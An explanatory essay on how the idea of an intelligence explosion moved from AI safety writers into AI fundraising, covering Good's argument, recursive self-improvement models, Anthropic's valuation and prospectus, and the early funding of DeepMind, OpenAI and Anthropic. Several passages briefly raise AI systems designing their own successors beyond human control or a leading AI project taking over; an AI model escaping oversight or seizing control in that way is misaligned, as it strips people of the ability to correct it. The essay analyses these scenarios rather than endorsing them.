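# Intelligence explosion narratives in AI fundraising and investment

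## What an intelligence explosion is and how investors value an AI company

An intelligence explosion is a rapid, compounding rise in AI capability caused by AI improving AI. The idea dates from the 1960s, but for most of its history it interested a fairly small number of people who worried about where AI might lead. In 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described it as a term long confined to AI safety circles. Founders, venture investors and data center builders now also use it to explain why AI deserves so much money.

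The two uses can sit very close together. On June 1, 2026, Anthropic (2026), the company that makes the Claude models, announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US securities regulator, a step towards selling shares to the public. Three days later came Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay in which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark warned that AI systems might before long design their own successors, and that people could lose control of the result. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, reported that some observers suspected hype ahead of the share sale. The suspicion is hard to check. A company that sincerely feared losing control of its technology might publish such an essay, and so might a company that wanted buyers to think it owned the most powerful technology in history. (The same company could also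 be both.)

### Good's argument

The argument comes from I. J. Good, a British mathematician who worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. Today such a machine is usually called a superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work.

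Good did not spell out that the process repeats. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) describes one AI creating a second and the second creating a third, each better than the last at AI research, among other things. In a company, the loop would work roughly like this. Researchers use a model that can write code and run experiments, which helps them find the next improvement sooner. They build that improvement into a new model, which is better at AI research, so they find the following improvement even sooner.

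Whether the loop accelerates depends on whether research speeds up faster than advances get harder to find. Suppose, for example, that the first round takes twelve months and each new model doubles the speed of research. The next rounds take six months, three months and six weeks, so the lab finishes four rounds in under two years instead of four years. But if each advance also takes twice as much research as the one before, every round takes twelve months, and the lab makes steady progress with no explosion. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and argues that people who model these loops have neglected it.

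Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same. It might lead to an explosion, but Ord also allows for two milder outcomes, in which AI research only speeds up by some multiple or the gains fizzle out. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow is therefore the weakest part of his argument.

The 1965 paper also gave a reason to build the machine quickly and a reason to worry about it, though both get less attention, as James Barrat pointed out in Gizmodo. Good held that human survival depended on building the machine early. He also wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge later complained that Good had not followed this worry far enough. Vinge (1993) argued in *Technological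 Singularity* that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits.

Vinge also quoted Good's forecast that someone would probably build the machine within the twentieth century. The forecast was wrong, but that doesn't refute Good's argument, which doesn't depend on a date. The lack of a date is awkward for an investor, who usually has to return money to clients within about ten years and so needs to know when an intelligence explosion would happen, as well as whether it would.

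### Three claims that people run together

"AI is building AI" can mean that AI speeds up research, that AI replaces the researchers, or that progress keeps accelerating without further human input. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these meanings. The report came out of a closed workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with researchers from AI companies, government and universities.

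The best supported of these claims is that AI speeds up research. One successful researcher at the workshop said that on well-chosen tasks a model did in 30 minutes what would have taken hours. Anthropic reported a larger gain a year later, with its typical engineer merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. In a poll of 130 of its research staff, the median guess was that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. Toner and colleagues stress that most evidence of this kind comes from companies that choose what to release, and they cite a study in which AI tools slowed programmers down. Still, it is now hard to doubt that there is some real speed-up.

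Replacing the researchers is a bigger step. Much of the work in a lab is engineering, such as writing code for an experiment or finding out why it crashed, and models are strong at that. The rest is closer to judgment, such as deciding which question to ask and which result to believe. An experiment at Anthropic shows how much of this work models could do in the spring of 2026. The problem was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time and designed every experiment themselves. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-size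 models. Axios reported that Clark put the chance that a model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, which is an informed guess from someone with a stake in the answer.

Even complete replacement would not guarantee that progress accelerates. Computer engineers have a rule for this, Amdahl's law: the parts of a process that do not speed up cap the speed of the whole. If AI does nine tenths of the work in no time at all and the last tenth takes as long as ever, the whole process runs ten times faster and no more. Anthropic has already met a mild version, as its engineers now produce code faster than their colleagues can review it. With people out of the loop, the company expects the pace to depend on compute, the chips, data centers and power that train and run AI. (It is easy to see why that prediction would interest anyone who finances data centers.)

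The experts at the workshop disagreed about whether AI progress was more likely to accelerate or to level off. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the question, because each camp starts from different assumptions about how AI research works and can reconcile the same evidence with its own view.

These claims imply very different valuations for an AI company. If AI only speeds up research, every lab with a good model benefits, and competition may pass most of the gains on to customers. If progress accelerates by itself, a lead of a few months could grow into one that no rival can close, and Ord lists a winner-take-all outcome among the dangers. A pitch can move from one claim to the other without anyone noticing. Eight times as much code is decent evidence that AI helps engineers, but it is little help in judging whether a lab could gain a lasting lead over its competitors.

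### How a private company gets a price

A young company usually raises money in funding rounds, in which it creates new shares and sells them to investors at an agreed price. Anthropic (2026) announced a $65 billion round, its Series H, at a post-money valuation of $965 billion, four days before it filed the draft prospectus. A post-money valuation includes the new cash, so the investors valued the existing company at $900 billion and bought a little under 7% of the whole.

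Anthropic's $965 billion valuation is the price of its newest shares multiplied by its total number of shares. Nobody paid that full amount, and the most optimistic buyers strongly influence the figure. It can also change quickly. Quartz (2026) noted that the valuation had been $380 billion in February, about 40% of the later figure.

Most such announcements also give run-rate revenue, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. A company that sold $4 billion of services last month can report a run rate of $48 billion. Anthropic's run rate passed $47 billion in May 2026, up from $10 billion at the end of 2025, according to Fortune (2026). The measure is useful for a company that is growing quickly, because a total for the past year would already be out of date when published. It also makes such a company look larger, because it scales up the best month so far as if that month were typical.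 Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* notes that run rate is not a standard accounting measure, and that some companies count bookings (orders) instead of revenue.

On these figures, the Series H investors paid about 20 times annual sales. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* puts the multiple at roughly 22, based on projected second-quarter revenue. At that price, investors were counting on very fast growth to continue, and most of what they bought was future sales. Those sales could come from a self-improvement scenario, in which AI automates AI research and progress speeds up sharply, or from ordinary growth in the number of businesses that pay for Claude. The price alone does not show which of these a buyer expected. The four investors whom Anthropic quoted in its announcement talked about customers, culture and commercial momentum, and none mentioned AI that builds AI, but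 a press release is a poor guide to investors' private reasoning.

Venture investors, who buy shares in young private companies, have a particular reason to care about extreme outcomes. A fund might put $10 million into each of thirty start-ups. If twenty fail completely, nine double the money, and one returns sixty times its stake, the fund turns $300 million into $780 million, with $600 million coming from a single company. Without that company, the fund would have lost more than a third of its money. So a venture investor, who can lose no more than the stake, tends to ask how big a company could get if everything went right, and to accept a high chance of failure. This reasoning can be formalized as expected payoff, the sum of an investment's possible returns, each multiplied by its probability. A 2% chance of a hundredfold return adds as much to that sum as a certain doubling.

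That reasoning reaches a limit with a company as large as Anthropic. A hundredfold return on its $965 billion valuation would be about $97 trillion, close to the world economy's annual output. An investor who hopes for start-up returns at that price needs an extraordinary story about the future.

So far this section has covered equity, or ownership. Shareholders have no promise of repayment, but they own a share of whatever the company becomes. A lender is owed a fixed sum with interest, and gets no more than that even if the borrower invents superintelligence. Lenders therefore care mostly about the risk that the company does badly, and a story about unlimited gains should influence them less than it influences shareholders.

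Convertible notes, which start as a loan and can turn into shares, explain a large loss in Anthropic's public prospectus of October 2026. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported a net loss of $80.7 billion beside that revenue, apparently for the first half of the year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that Anthropic's shares had become more valuable, which raised the value of the notes that convert into them, and the accounts treat that increase as a loss. The company had not spent $80 billion, and its cash flow over the half-year was positive, at $3.9 billion.

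Capital expenditure is spending on assets that last for years, such as data centers, whereas equity and debt are ways to raise money. An AI company can avoid much of this spending by renting. Anthropic has signed for up to five gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and the chip company Broadcom. Mowshowitz puts its total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion, more than five times the $141 billion it had raised. Where a supplier builds and owns the data center, the capital expenditure appears in the supplier's accounts, and Anthropic is committed to paying for the capacity. A belief about how fast AI will improve can therefore lead suppliers to invest the money of people who never bought shares in an AI lab.

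### Two questions about the money

Pitches, prospectuses and investors' essays can largely show whether people used the idea of an intelligence explosion to justify investment. Mowshowitz, for example, reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan whose core is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement.

The other question is whether public warnings that AI could accelerate its own development, with dangerous results, raised the payoff that investors saw in racing. Racing means spending to reach advanced AI before rivals do, with somewhat less caution. If the warnings did raise that payoff, people who were trying to slow down a dangerous technology may have helped to fund it.

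Even if investors justify an investment with the story of an intelligence explosion, warnings about one may not have led them to invest. People often find reasons for a decision after they have made it. A fund that bought shares because sales had more than quadrupled in five months might still put the story in a letter to its clients. The story can also come from somewhere other than a warning. A founder can look at a chart of rising AI test scores and conclude that AI will soon do AI research, without having read about the dangers. Warnings and investment may also rise together because better models prompt both.

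Investors who hear a warning are told that the payoff may be enormous, but also that governments might step in, that the technology might escape control, or that the company might stop. Anthropic wrote in its essay that it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, which is unlikely to appeal to an investor who wants quick growth. Belief in the scenario can also count against raising money from the public. Sam Altman, the chief executive of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, said that the faster self-improvement looked likely to go, the stronger the case could be for delaying a public offering, according to R&D World's account of a report in The Information. To show that warnings raised the payoff, one would need to find investors who heard a warning and then invested more, or sooner, than the sales figures and the models themselves would have led them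 to.

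## How the idea passed from AI safety writers to the first investors

For decades after Good's paper, investors who believed in an intelligence explosion had almost nothing to invest in, because hardly any company was trying to cause one. This changed around 2010. The people who brought the idea to investors were few enough to name individually, and most of them were worried about AI or soon would be. Emails and company announcements from the time document some of what they did. The rest depends on what they remembered years later, when several of them were competitors or on opposing sides of lawsuits.

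### Yudkowsky, Thiel and the Singularity Summit

Eliezer Yudkowsky is now perhaps the best-known advocate of stopping AI development, but he started out wanting to hurry it along. DT Next's *DoomsdAI*, a reprint of a New York Times profile, describes a self-taught teenager who fell in with a group of online futurists, the Extropians. He became enchanted by the singularity, the hypothetical point at which AI overtakes human intelligence, and he wanted to build the machine himself. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who knew him then, remembers that he seemed to think nobody else on the planet was smart enough. In 2000 Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence to do it. (The institute is now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI.)

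Yudkowsky changed his mind in stages. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) write that he realized in 2001 that such a machine would not necessarily be friendly, and in 2003 that making it friendly would be hard. This is his own account, written two decades later, but the institute's publications from those years broadly fit it.

The reversal was also limited. Yudkowsky still expected an intelligence explosion, and in 2005 he moved to the San Francisco Bay Area to work on AI that would care about human welfare. He did not demand that everyone stop until much later. So wealthy Californians who met him in those years heard, roughly, that somebody was going to build a machine of almost unlimited power and that careful people should build it first, a message that could easily appeal to an investor.

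Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and was the first outside investor in Facebook, got to know Yudkowsky in the mid-2000s. He became one of the institute's largest donors, giving more than $1 million, and backed the Singularity Summit, a conference the institute started in 2006. These were gifts, so they are poor evidence that he expected to make money from AI. Thiel's 2008 essay, *The Optimistic Thought Experiment*, comes closer to an investor's reasoning. He argued that investors may as well plan for the futures that turn out well, since nobody can collect on a bet that the world ends. A reader who accepts this argument can believe a warning about AI and still leave the bad outcomes out of investment decisions.

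### DeepMind's first investors

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. Legg both wanted to build AGI and feared it before he had any investors. A commenter on *The Toxoplasma of AGI Doom and Capabilities*, a LessWrong forum post, recalls that Legg used to comment on the blog where Yudkowsky wrote, and that the Singularity Institute had given him a cash prize for his research. The commenter thinks the two men came out of the same small circle and that neither recruited the other, which seems right. Legg did much to popularize the term AGI, and in a 2011 interview he called AI his number one risk for the century.

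Legg and Hassabis needed money. In Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 biography of Hassabis, as retold in the newsletter Millicosm's *Book Review*, Legg took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. Keach Hagey tells much the same story in *The Optimist* (2025), a biography of Sam Altman. Press accounts place the pitch at a party in Thiel's San Francisco house, and Hassabis has recalled that he got Thiel's attention by talking about chess instead of AI. The New York Times put the resulting investment at £1.4 million, then about $2.25 million.

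These accounts are all recollections, but the introduction itself is very well attested. Yudkowsky and Soares confirm it in their book, where they list it among the effects of MIRI's work that they now regard "with ambivalence or regret". They are unlikely to have invented a role in starting something that they believe will kill everyone.

Why Thiel invested is less certain. When Wired ran an excerpt from Hagey's book, its headline credited his relationship with Yudkowsky with launching the AI revolution, which is a lot to hang on one introduction. Mallaby gives a more ordinary motive. On a podcast that Shortform (2026) summarized, he said that Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm Founders Fund, championed the deal at a time when most people considered AI a dead end, and that Thiel encouraged his partners to make bets of that kind. According to a *Book review* on LessWrong of the same biography,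 Thiel was comfortable with DeepMind in 2010 partly because the investment was so contrarian, and by late 2012 he refused to put in more because it had become too expensive and too mainstream. (The reviewer finds "too mainstream" bizarre for 2012, and it is.)

If Thiel had been betting mainly on an intelligence explosion, growing interest from other people should not have put him off, since DeepMind's chances of causing one had, if anything, gone up. He seems to have acted more like a venture investor who wanted a cheap stake in a company that everyone else had overlooked. Yudkowsky's circle helped by letting him see the company early, which is different from persuading him that the payoff was enormous.

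Jaan Tallinn is a clearer example of someone who invested because of the warnings. Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and was alarmed. He then bought a stake in DeepMind and sat on its board. He has since said that he wanted to be close enough to the technology to argue for caution, and that he preferred AI companies to take money from people who worried about the risks. Elon Musk also bought a stake, and told CNBC in 2014 that he had done so to keep an eye on AI, not for the return.

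These two heard that AI was dangerous, concluded that they should have some influence over whoever was building it, and found that the way to get influence over a start-up is to fund it. But a minority shareholder's influence lasts only as long as they hold the shares. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, reportedly for more than $500 million. Walter Isaacson recounts in his biography of Musk that Musk and Nosek had tried to raise money for a rival offer. The worried investors made a profit on the sale but lost their influence over the company.

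### OpenAI as an answer to Google

Six months after the sale, Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence* (2014), which brought the argument to a much larger audience. Bostrom examined how fast an intelligence explosion might happen, and called the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a "takeoff". He argued that in a fast takeoff, the leading project could get far enough ahead of its rivals to shape the world as it liked. He meant this as a danger, but anyone who accepted the argument would also want to know who was in the lead, and in 2014 the obvious answer was Google.

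Musk recommended the book on Twitter that August, adding that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In February 2015 Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and he too recommended Bostrom's book. In a follow-up post he thanked the people who had read his drafts, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, and Luke Muehlhauser, who then headed Yudkowsky's institute. The post is written evidence that Altman was taking advice from people at the center of AI safety months before OpenAI existed.

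The plan for a new lab followed quickly. On May 25, 2015, Altman emailed Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded that the answer was almost definitely no. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first, and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". He was using a warning about AI as a reason to race to build it.

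Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI made many more such messages public. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* goes through the exhibits one by one. In June 2015 Altman proposed a lab whose mission was to create the first general AI, with safety as "a first-class requirement". In October he asked Musk for a $100 million commitment and proposed that the two of them start a safety board, to act as a "second key" before the lab released anything dangerous. In November Musk suggested the name Freemind, as the opposite of what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He also said he would take time away from Tesla and SpaceX because, if he really believed that AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, then "action should follow belief".

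These emails are better evidence than the same people's testimony in 2026. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Musk testified that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'". Page is the co-founder of Google, and the insult was meant for someone who puts humans ahead of digital life. Musk dated the conversation to 2015, but Isaacson's biography places it at a birthday party in 2013. By the time of the trial, Musk was also suing for more than $150 billion and owned a competing AI company. OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that Musk had lost a power struggle and was suffering from "sour grapes". The verdict doesn't help decide between the two sides, because the jury found that Musk had sued too late and never ruled on the merits, according to *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against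 OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

The testimony and the old emails agree at least on the fear of DeepMind. Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, testified that the first thing he remembered Musk asking at a dinner about AI was "Is Demis Hassabis evil?", Digitpatrox reported. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes a February 2016 email in which Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Musk in 2017 that the lab existed to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", and that they all worried Hassabis might create one.

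The founders also discussed the intelligence explosion itself. In January 2016 someone sent Musk an essay arguing that OpenAI's promise to publish its work could be dangerous. Sutskever replied that the essay was about a "hard takeoff", a very fast intelligence explosion. He granted that if one happened, and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal, and that in the meantime openness was useful for recruiting. Musk answered "Yup". This is an unusually clear example of an argument from the safety literature influencing how a frontier lab (a company that trains the most capable general AI models) planned to behave. The argument pushed OpenAI towards secrecy but did not change its decision to build the technology.

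OpenAI started as a nonprofit, so its first backers were donors who received no shares. Musk wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment because he thought $100 million would sound hopeless compared with what Google and Facebook were spending, and he promised to cover whatever others did not. Roytburg says Musk actually donated at least $38 million.

In 2017 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that treats AI risk as a priority, also pledged OpenAI $30 million over three years, and its leader, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Karnofsky apparently did not want OpenAI to turn to investors. Musk's aide Shivon Zilis wrote to him that September, in a message that became a trial exhibit, that Altman had said the idea of a for-profit company "irked" Karnofsky, who might offer more money if OpenAI remained a nonprofit.

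By December 2016 Musk thought that the nonprofit form might have been a mistake, since DeepMind was moving very fast and people at OpenAI felt less urgency. In the summer of 2017 Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise well over $100 million, expecting that a data center alone would cost that much. In January 2018 Musk wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, a researcher whom Musk had hired away to Tesla, agreed and said that a for-profit company would probably attract a lot of investment. OpenAI created one in 2019. Its founders had set out to keep a dangerous technology away from Google, found that they would have to match Google's spending, and went looking for investors.

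Musk seems to have seen the risk early. When he asked Nvidia's chief executive for one of the company's first AI supercomputers in April 2016, he described OpenAI's goal as safe AGI, "and hopefully not paving the road to hell with good intentions".

### Anthropic's first rounds

Anthropic came out of a dispute inside OpenAI. According to Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), Amodei and his future co-founders disagreed fundamentally with Altman and other executives about how seriously to take the possibility that AI would devastate civilization. Hao connects Amodei's side with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many effective altruists rank rogue AI among the worst threats to humanity's future. Amodei's group left OpenAI at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic in 2021.

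Anthropic's first investors came largely from the AI safety and effective altruism communities. In May 2021 the company announced a $124 million round led by Jaan Tallinn. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was then a prominent effective altruist, led the next round, which raised $580 million in April 2022. About $500 million of that came from his companies.

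It's reasonable to call this money partly safety-motivated. Tallinn and Moskovitz had been giving to AI safety research for years with no prospect of a return, so there is good reason to believe that safety influenced where they invested. Bankman-Fried also ran a charitable fund that listed AI risk among its main concerns. But all of them bought shares when they could have given the money to a research institute, which suggests they also wanted a return. Expected returns alone would hardly have justified putting half a billion dollars into a year-old company with no product on sale. The two motives supported each other, and it would be very hard to say now how large each was.

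FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing from its customers. The lawyers who wound up the exchange sold its stake in Anthropic, a little under 8%, for about $1.3 billion in 2024. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, those shares would have been worth tens of billions of dollars. The original investment was made at least partly out of worry about AI, but later investors could see how much the shares had gained without sharing that worry.

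In 2023 Tallinn told Semafor that his strategy of investing in AI companies to make them safer had failed. Musk similarly told the editor of The Economist in July 2026 that founding OpenAI, and the later split that produced Anthropic, had unintentionally sped up the race he had hoped to slow, according to The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026). By then both companies were his competitors, which is a reason to treat the remark with some caution.

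### Altman's post of February 2023

The most quoted evidence for a link between warnings and investment is a few lines Altman posted on Twitter on February 3, 2023. Smoking Robot's *What The Hell Is This Photo Sam Altman Posted* (2023) reproduces them. Altman wrote that Yudkowsky "has IMO done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had interested many in Altman's circle in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funded when the subject was "extremely outside the overton window" (far outside the range of views considered respectable), and had been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for it.

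Altman was in a position to know some of this. He was there when OpenAI started, and he knows best what got him interested in AGI. He had no part in DeepMind's first funding, but he knew Thiel well, and Yudkowsky's own book now corroborates that part. The opening claim, "more than anyone else", can't have been a considered ranking. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind nearly every leading language model, and Altman himself had led the company that released ChatGPT to the public two months earlier.

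Altman's peace prize remark was also a joke at Yudkowsky's expense. Yudkowsky had been telling large audiences that companies like Altman's would get everybody killed, so being thanked for his help would sting. Three weeks later Altman posted a grinning photograph of himself with Yudkowsky and the musician Grimes, which Smoking Robot took as Altman's retort. The remark had a serious side too. Altman went on to say that he thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and take off slowly. On that view, anyone who had sped up the work had done the world a favor.

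The claim about OpenAI is harder to confirm than the one about DeepMind. In December 2022 Yudkowsky wrote that, so far as he could remember, he and Altman had never met, so any influence on the decision must have come through his writing or through other people. In the emails of May and June 2015 proposing the lab, Altman mentions Google but not Yudkowsky. Altman has also given Musk similar credit. Fortune (2026) reported that in a message used as evidence at the trial, apparently written by Altman, he told Musk that OpenAI would not have happened without him and complained about Musk's public attacks. Both statements may be true, since a project can depend on several people. But Altman made each of them to someone whose criticism had annoyed him, so he had another reason to praise them.

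A more serious doubt is whether any of this changed what happened. One commenter on the LessWrong post grants that Yudkowsky may have helped bring about OpenAI, but questions whether OpenAI sped up AI progress much. Another thinks it did. Yudkowsky's defenders sometimes argue that he improved matters. They say general AI was coming anyway, from finance or the big technology companies, and that thanks to him the founders of some leading labs at least took the danger seriously.

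There is decent evidence that big companies needed no encouragement from AI safety writers to invest in AI. Google had started a deep learning group by 2011, and Facebook opened a lab in 2013. In pretrial testimony quoted by PC Gamer, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said his company had followed DeepMind because neural networks showed promise in areas like language translation. That commercial reason would have existed without Yudkowsky's writing. However, Google had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT and had not released it to the public, so OpenAI probably did bring the commercial rush forward by some months or years.

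The claim that other funders would have taken less care is harder to judge. OpenAI's founders planned a safety board and discussed when to stop publishing, which a purely commercial lab might not have done in 2015. Yet within two years they were looking for ways to match Google's spending. DeepMind's worried shareholders could not stop Google from buying the company.

The argument that others would have invested is weakest for DeepMind in 2010, when very few investors would listen to anyone who talked about general AI. Hassabis and Legg might still have found the money elsewhere. Tallinn is an obvious candidate, but he too had come to AI through Yudkowsky's essays, so he might not have invested without the warnings. Horizons Ventures, the fund of the Hong Kong billionaire Li Ka-shing, also invested in DeepMind in its early years and had no known interest in AI safety.

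## How a self-improvement scenario changes what a company is worth

An investor can think an intelligence explosion unlikely and still pay far more for an AI company because of it. DeepMind's and OpenAI's early backers may never have done the sum, but it is a short one. It is an expected payoff with only two possible futures. In the ordinary one, AI keeps improving at roughly its recent pace, and the company is worth whatever its future sales justify. In the self-improvement scenario, the company owns part of something much larger:

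Value = (1 − p) × ordinary value + p × s × W

Here p is the probability of the scenario, W is the total value, in today's money, that AI creates in it, and s is the fraction of W that reaches this company's shareholders.

The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a company has an ordinary value of $300 billion, p is 5%, s is 30% and W is $20 trillion. The ordinary future contributes $285 billion and the scenario contributes $300 billion, for a total of $585 billion. More than half of the price comes from a scenario the investor considers 5% likely. If the investor lowers p to 2%, the total drops to $414 billion.

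| Illustrative value, in billions of dollars | s = 10% | s = 30% | s = 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1% | 317 | 357 | 417 |
| p = 2% | 334 | 414 | 534 |
| p = 5% | 385 | 585 | 885 |
| p = 10% | 470 | 870 | 1,470 |

When s is 30%, each extra percentage point of p adds $57 billion. It would be very hard to show with evidence that p is 5% rather than 2%, so two sensible people can easily differ by $171 billion on what the same company is worth. This also makes the argument convenient for a founder, who can raise the price a lot just by persuading investors that the scenario is possible.

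W is even more of a guess than p. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research group Forethought, argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in under a decade, because the research effort supplied by AI is growing about 25-fold a year while human research effort grows by about 4%. On that view, $20 trillion looks rather low, since it is less than a quarter of the world's annual economic output.

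But AI could get much better at AI research without getting much better at anything else people pay for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls this a narrow acceleration and shows that it need not speed up economic growth. The paper cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over three years. If the acceleration stayed narrow, W could be a small fraction of $20 trillion.

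A company's value also depends on when the scenario arrives. An investor who wants a return of 12% a year should value a dollar received in ten years at 32 cents today. A W of $20 trillion in present value means about $28 trillion if the scenario arrives in three years, and about $62 trillion if it takes ten.

### Why acceleration makes a lead valuable

In ordinary times, a small technical lead in AI is not worth very much, because rivals soon catch up. Suppose two labs follow the same path, one of them m months behind, and capability doubles every T months. The leader's AI is then 2^(m/T) times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every twelve months, a six-month lead makes the leader's AI about 1.4 times as capable. If the doubling time falls to three months, the same lead makes it four times as capable. The gap widens because the leader makes more progress in six months than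 before, even though the rival hasn't slowed down.

Self-improvement doesn't have to continue without limit to change what a company is worth. Ord notes that even a one-off, tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of progress each year, at the old pace. A lab that got this speed-up six months before its rival would make five years of progress before the rival sped up. The leader might then sell products nobody else could make and take a much larger share of the market.

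The formula relies on doubling capability, but there is no agreed unit for measuring it. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which improve in a roughly straight line on the usual rating scale while their odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Both descriptions are correct. "Four times as capable" could therefore mean a product that customers badly want or one they can barely tell apart from the cheaper option.

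A lead can also disappear. A trained model is a file, so a thief who copied it would get the whole lead at once. Researchers who change jobs take ideas with them, and competitors can learn a lot by studying a product on the market. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from May 2026 that open models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones by four months. If capability doubles every twelve months, that gap makes the best closed model about 1.3 times as capable as the best open one. If it doubles every three months, the ratio is about 2.5. A lab can protect its lead by keeping its best model for internal use, but then it can't sell that model.

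In *Anthropic*, an analyst's note for the private-markets data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) estimates that a lead on AI benchmarks has a half-life of six to twelve months. Rolfes thinks Anthropic is better protected by the cost of switching for customers who have built Claude into their own systems. That cost is a good reason to expect steady sales if there is no intelligence explosion. It might matter much less if a rival's AI suddenly became several times better, especially if that AI could also do the work of switching.

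Compute limits every lab, including the leader. If labs need more chips to test their ideas, a lab with better ideas still has to wait for the same few suppliers as its competitors. Some labs even depend on a competitor for compute. According to Rolfes, Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity from SpaceX, whose xAI division competes with it, and either side can end the arrangement with 90 days' notice. SpaceX might well reconsider if Anthropic began to take a clear lead.

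### When progress would run away

Whether T keeps falling depends on whether research speeds up faster than the remaining problems get harder. Economists summarize this with a number called the returns to research effort, or r, which is roughly the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency when research effort doubles. Once AI does all the research, doubling software efficiency lets a lab run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so each gain in efficiency also increases research effort. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady rate if r is exactly 1, and fades if r is below 1.

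In the earlier example, each new model doubles the speed of research, and the first round takes 12 months. In the steady case, each advance takes twice as much research as the one before, so r is 1 and every round takes 12 months. If each advance takes three times as much, r is about 0.6, and the next two rounds take 18 and 27 months. If each takes one and a half times as much, r is about 1.7, and the next two rounds take 9 months and just under 7.

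Chan and colleagues, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, report central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range after full automation and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They stress that the data are limited and the uncertainty is large.

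Taken literally, the example with an r of 1.7 has an absurd result. Each round takes three quarters as long as the last, so the lab would get through infinitely many generations of AI in 48 months. Ord shows that growth can head for infinity by a fixed date only if the length of a round (the generation time) shrinks towards zero quickly enough. He thinks this is very unlikely. Improving the software around a model can take seconds, but designing better pretraining takes months and a new way of making chips can take decades. Chan and colleagues point out that a single large training run can now last three months or more.

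If generation time has a minimum, Ord expects growth to speed up for a while, settle into a fast exponential, and then level off. Investors needn't care much whether growth is infinite or enormous, but the minimum matters to them because it limits how short T can get, and therefore how much a lead can be worth.

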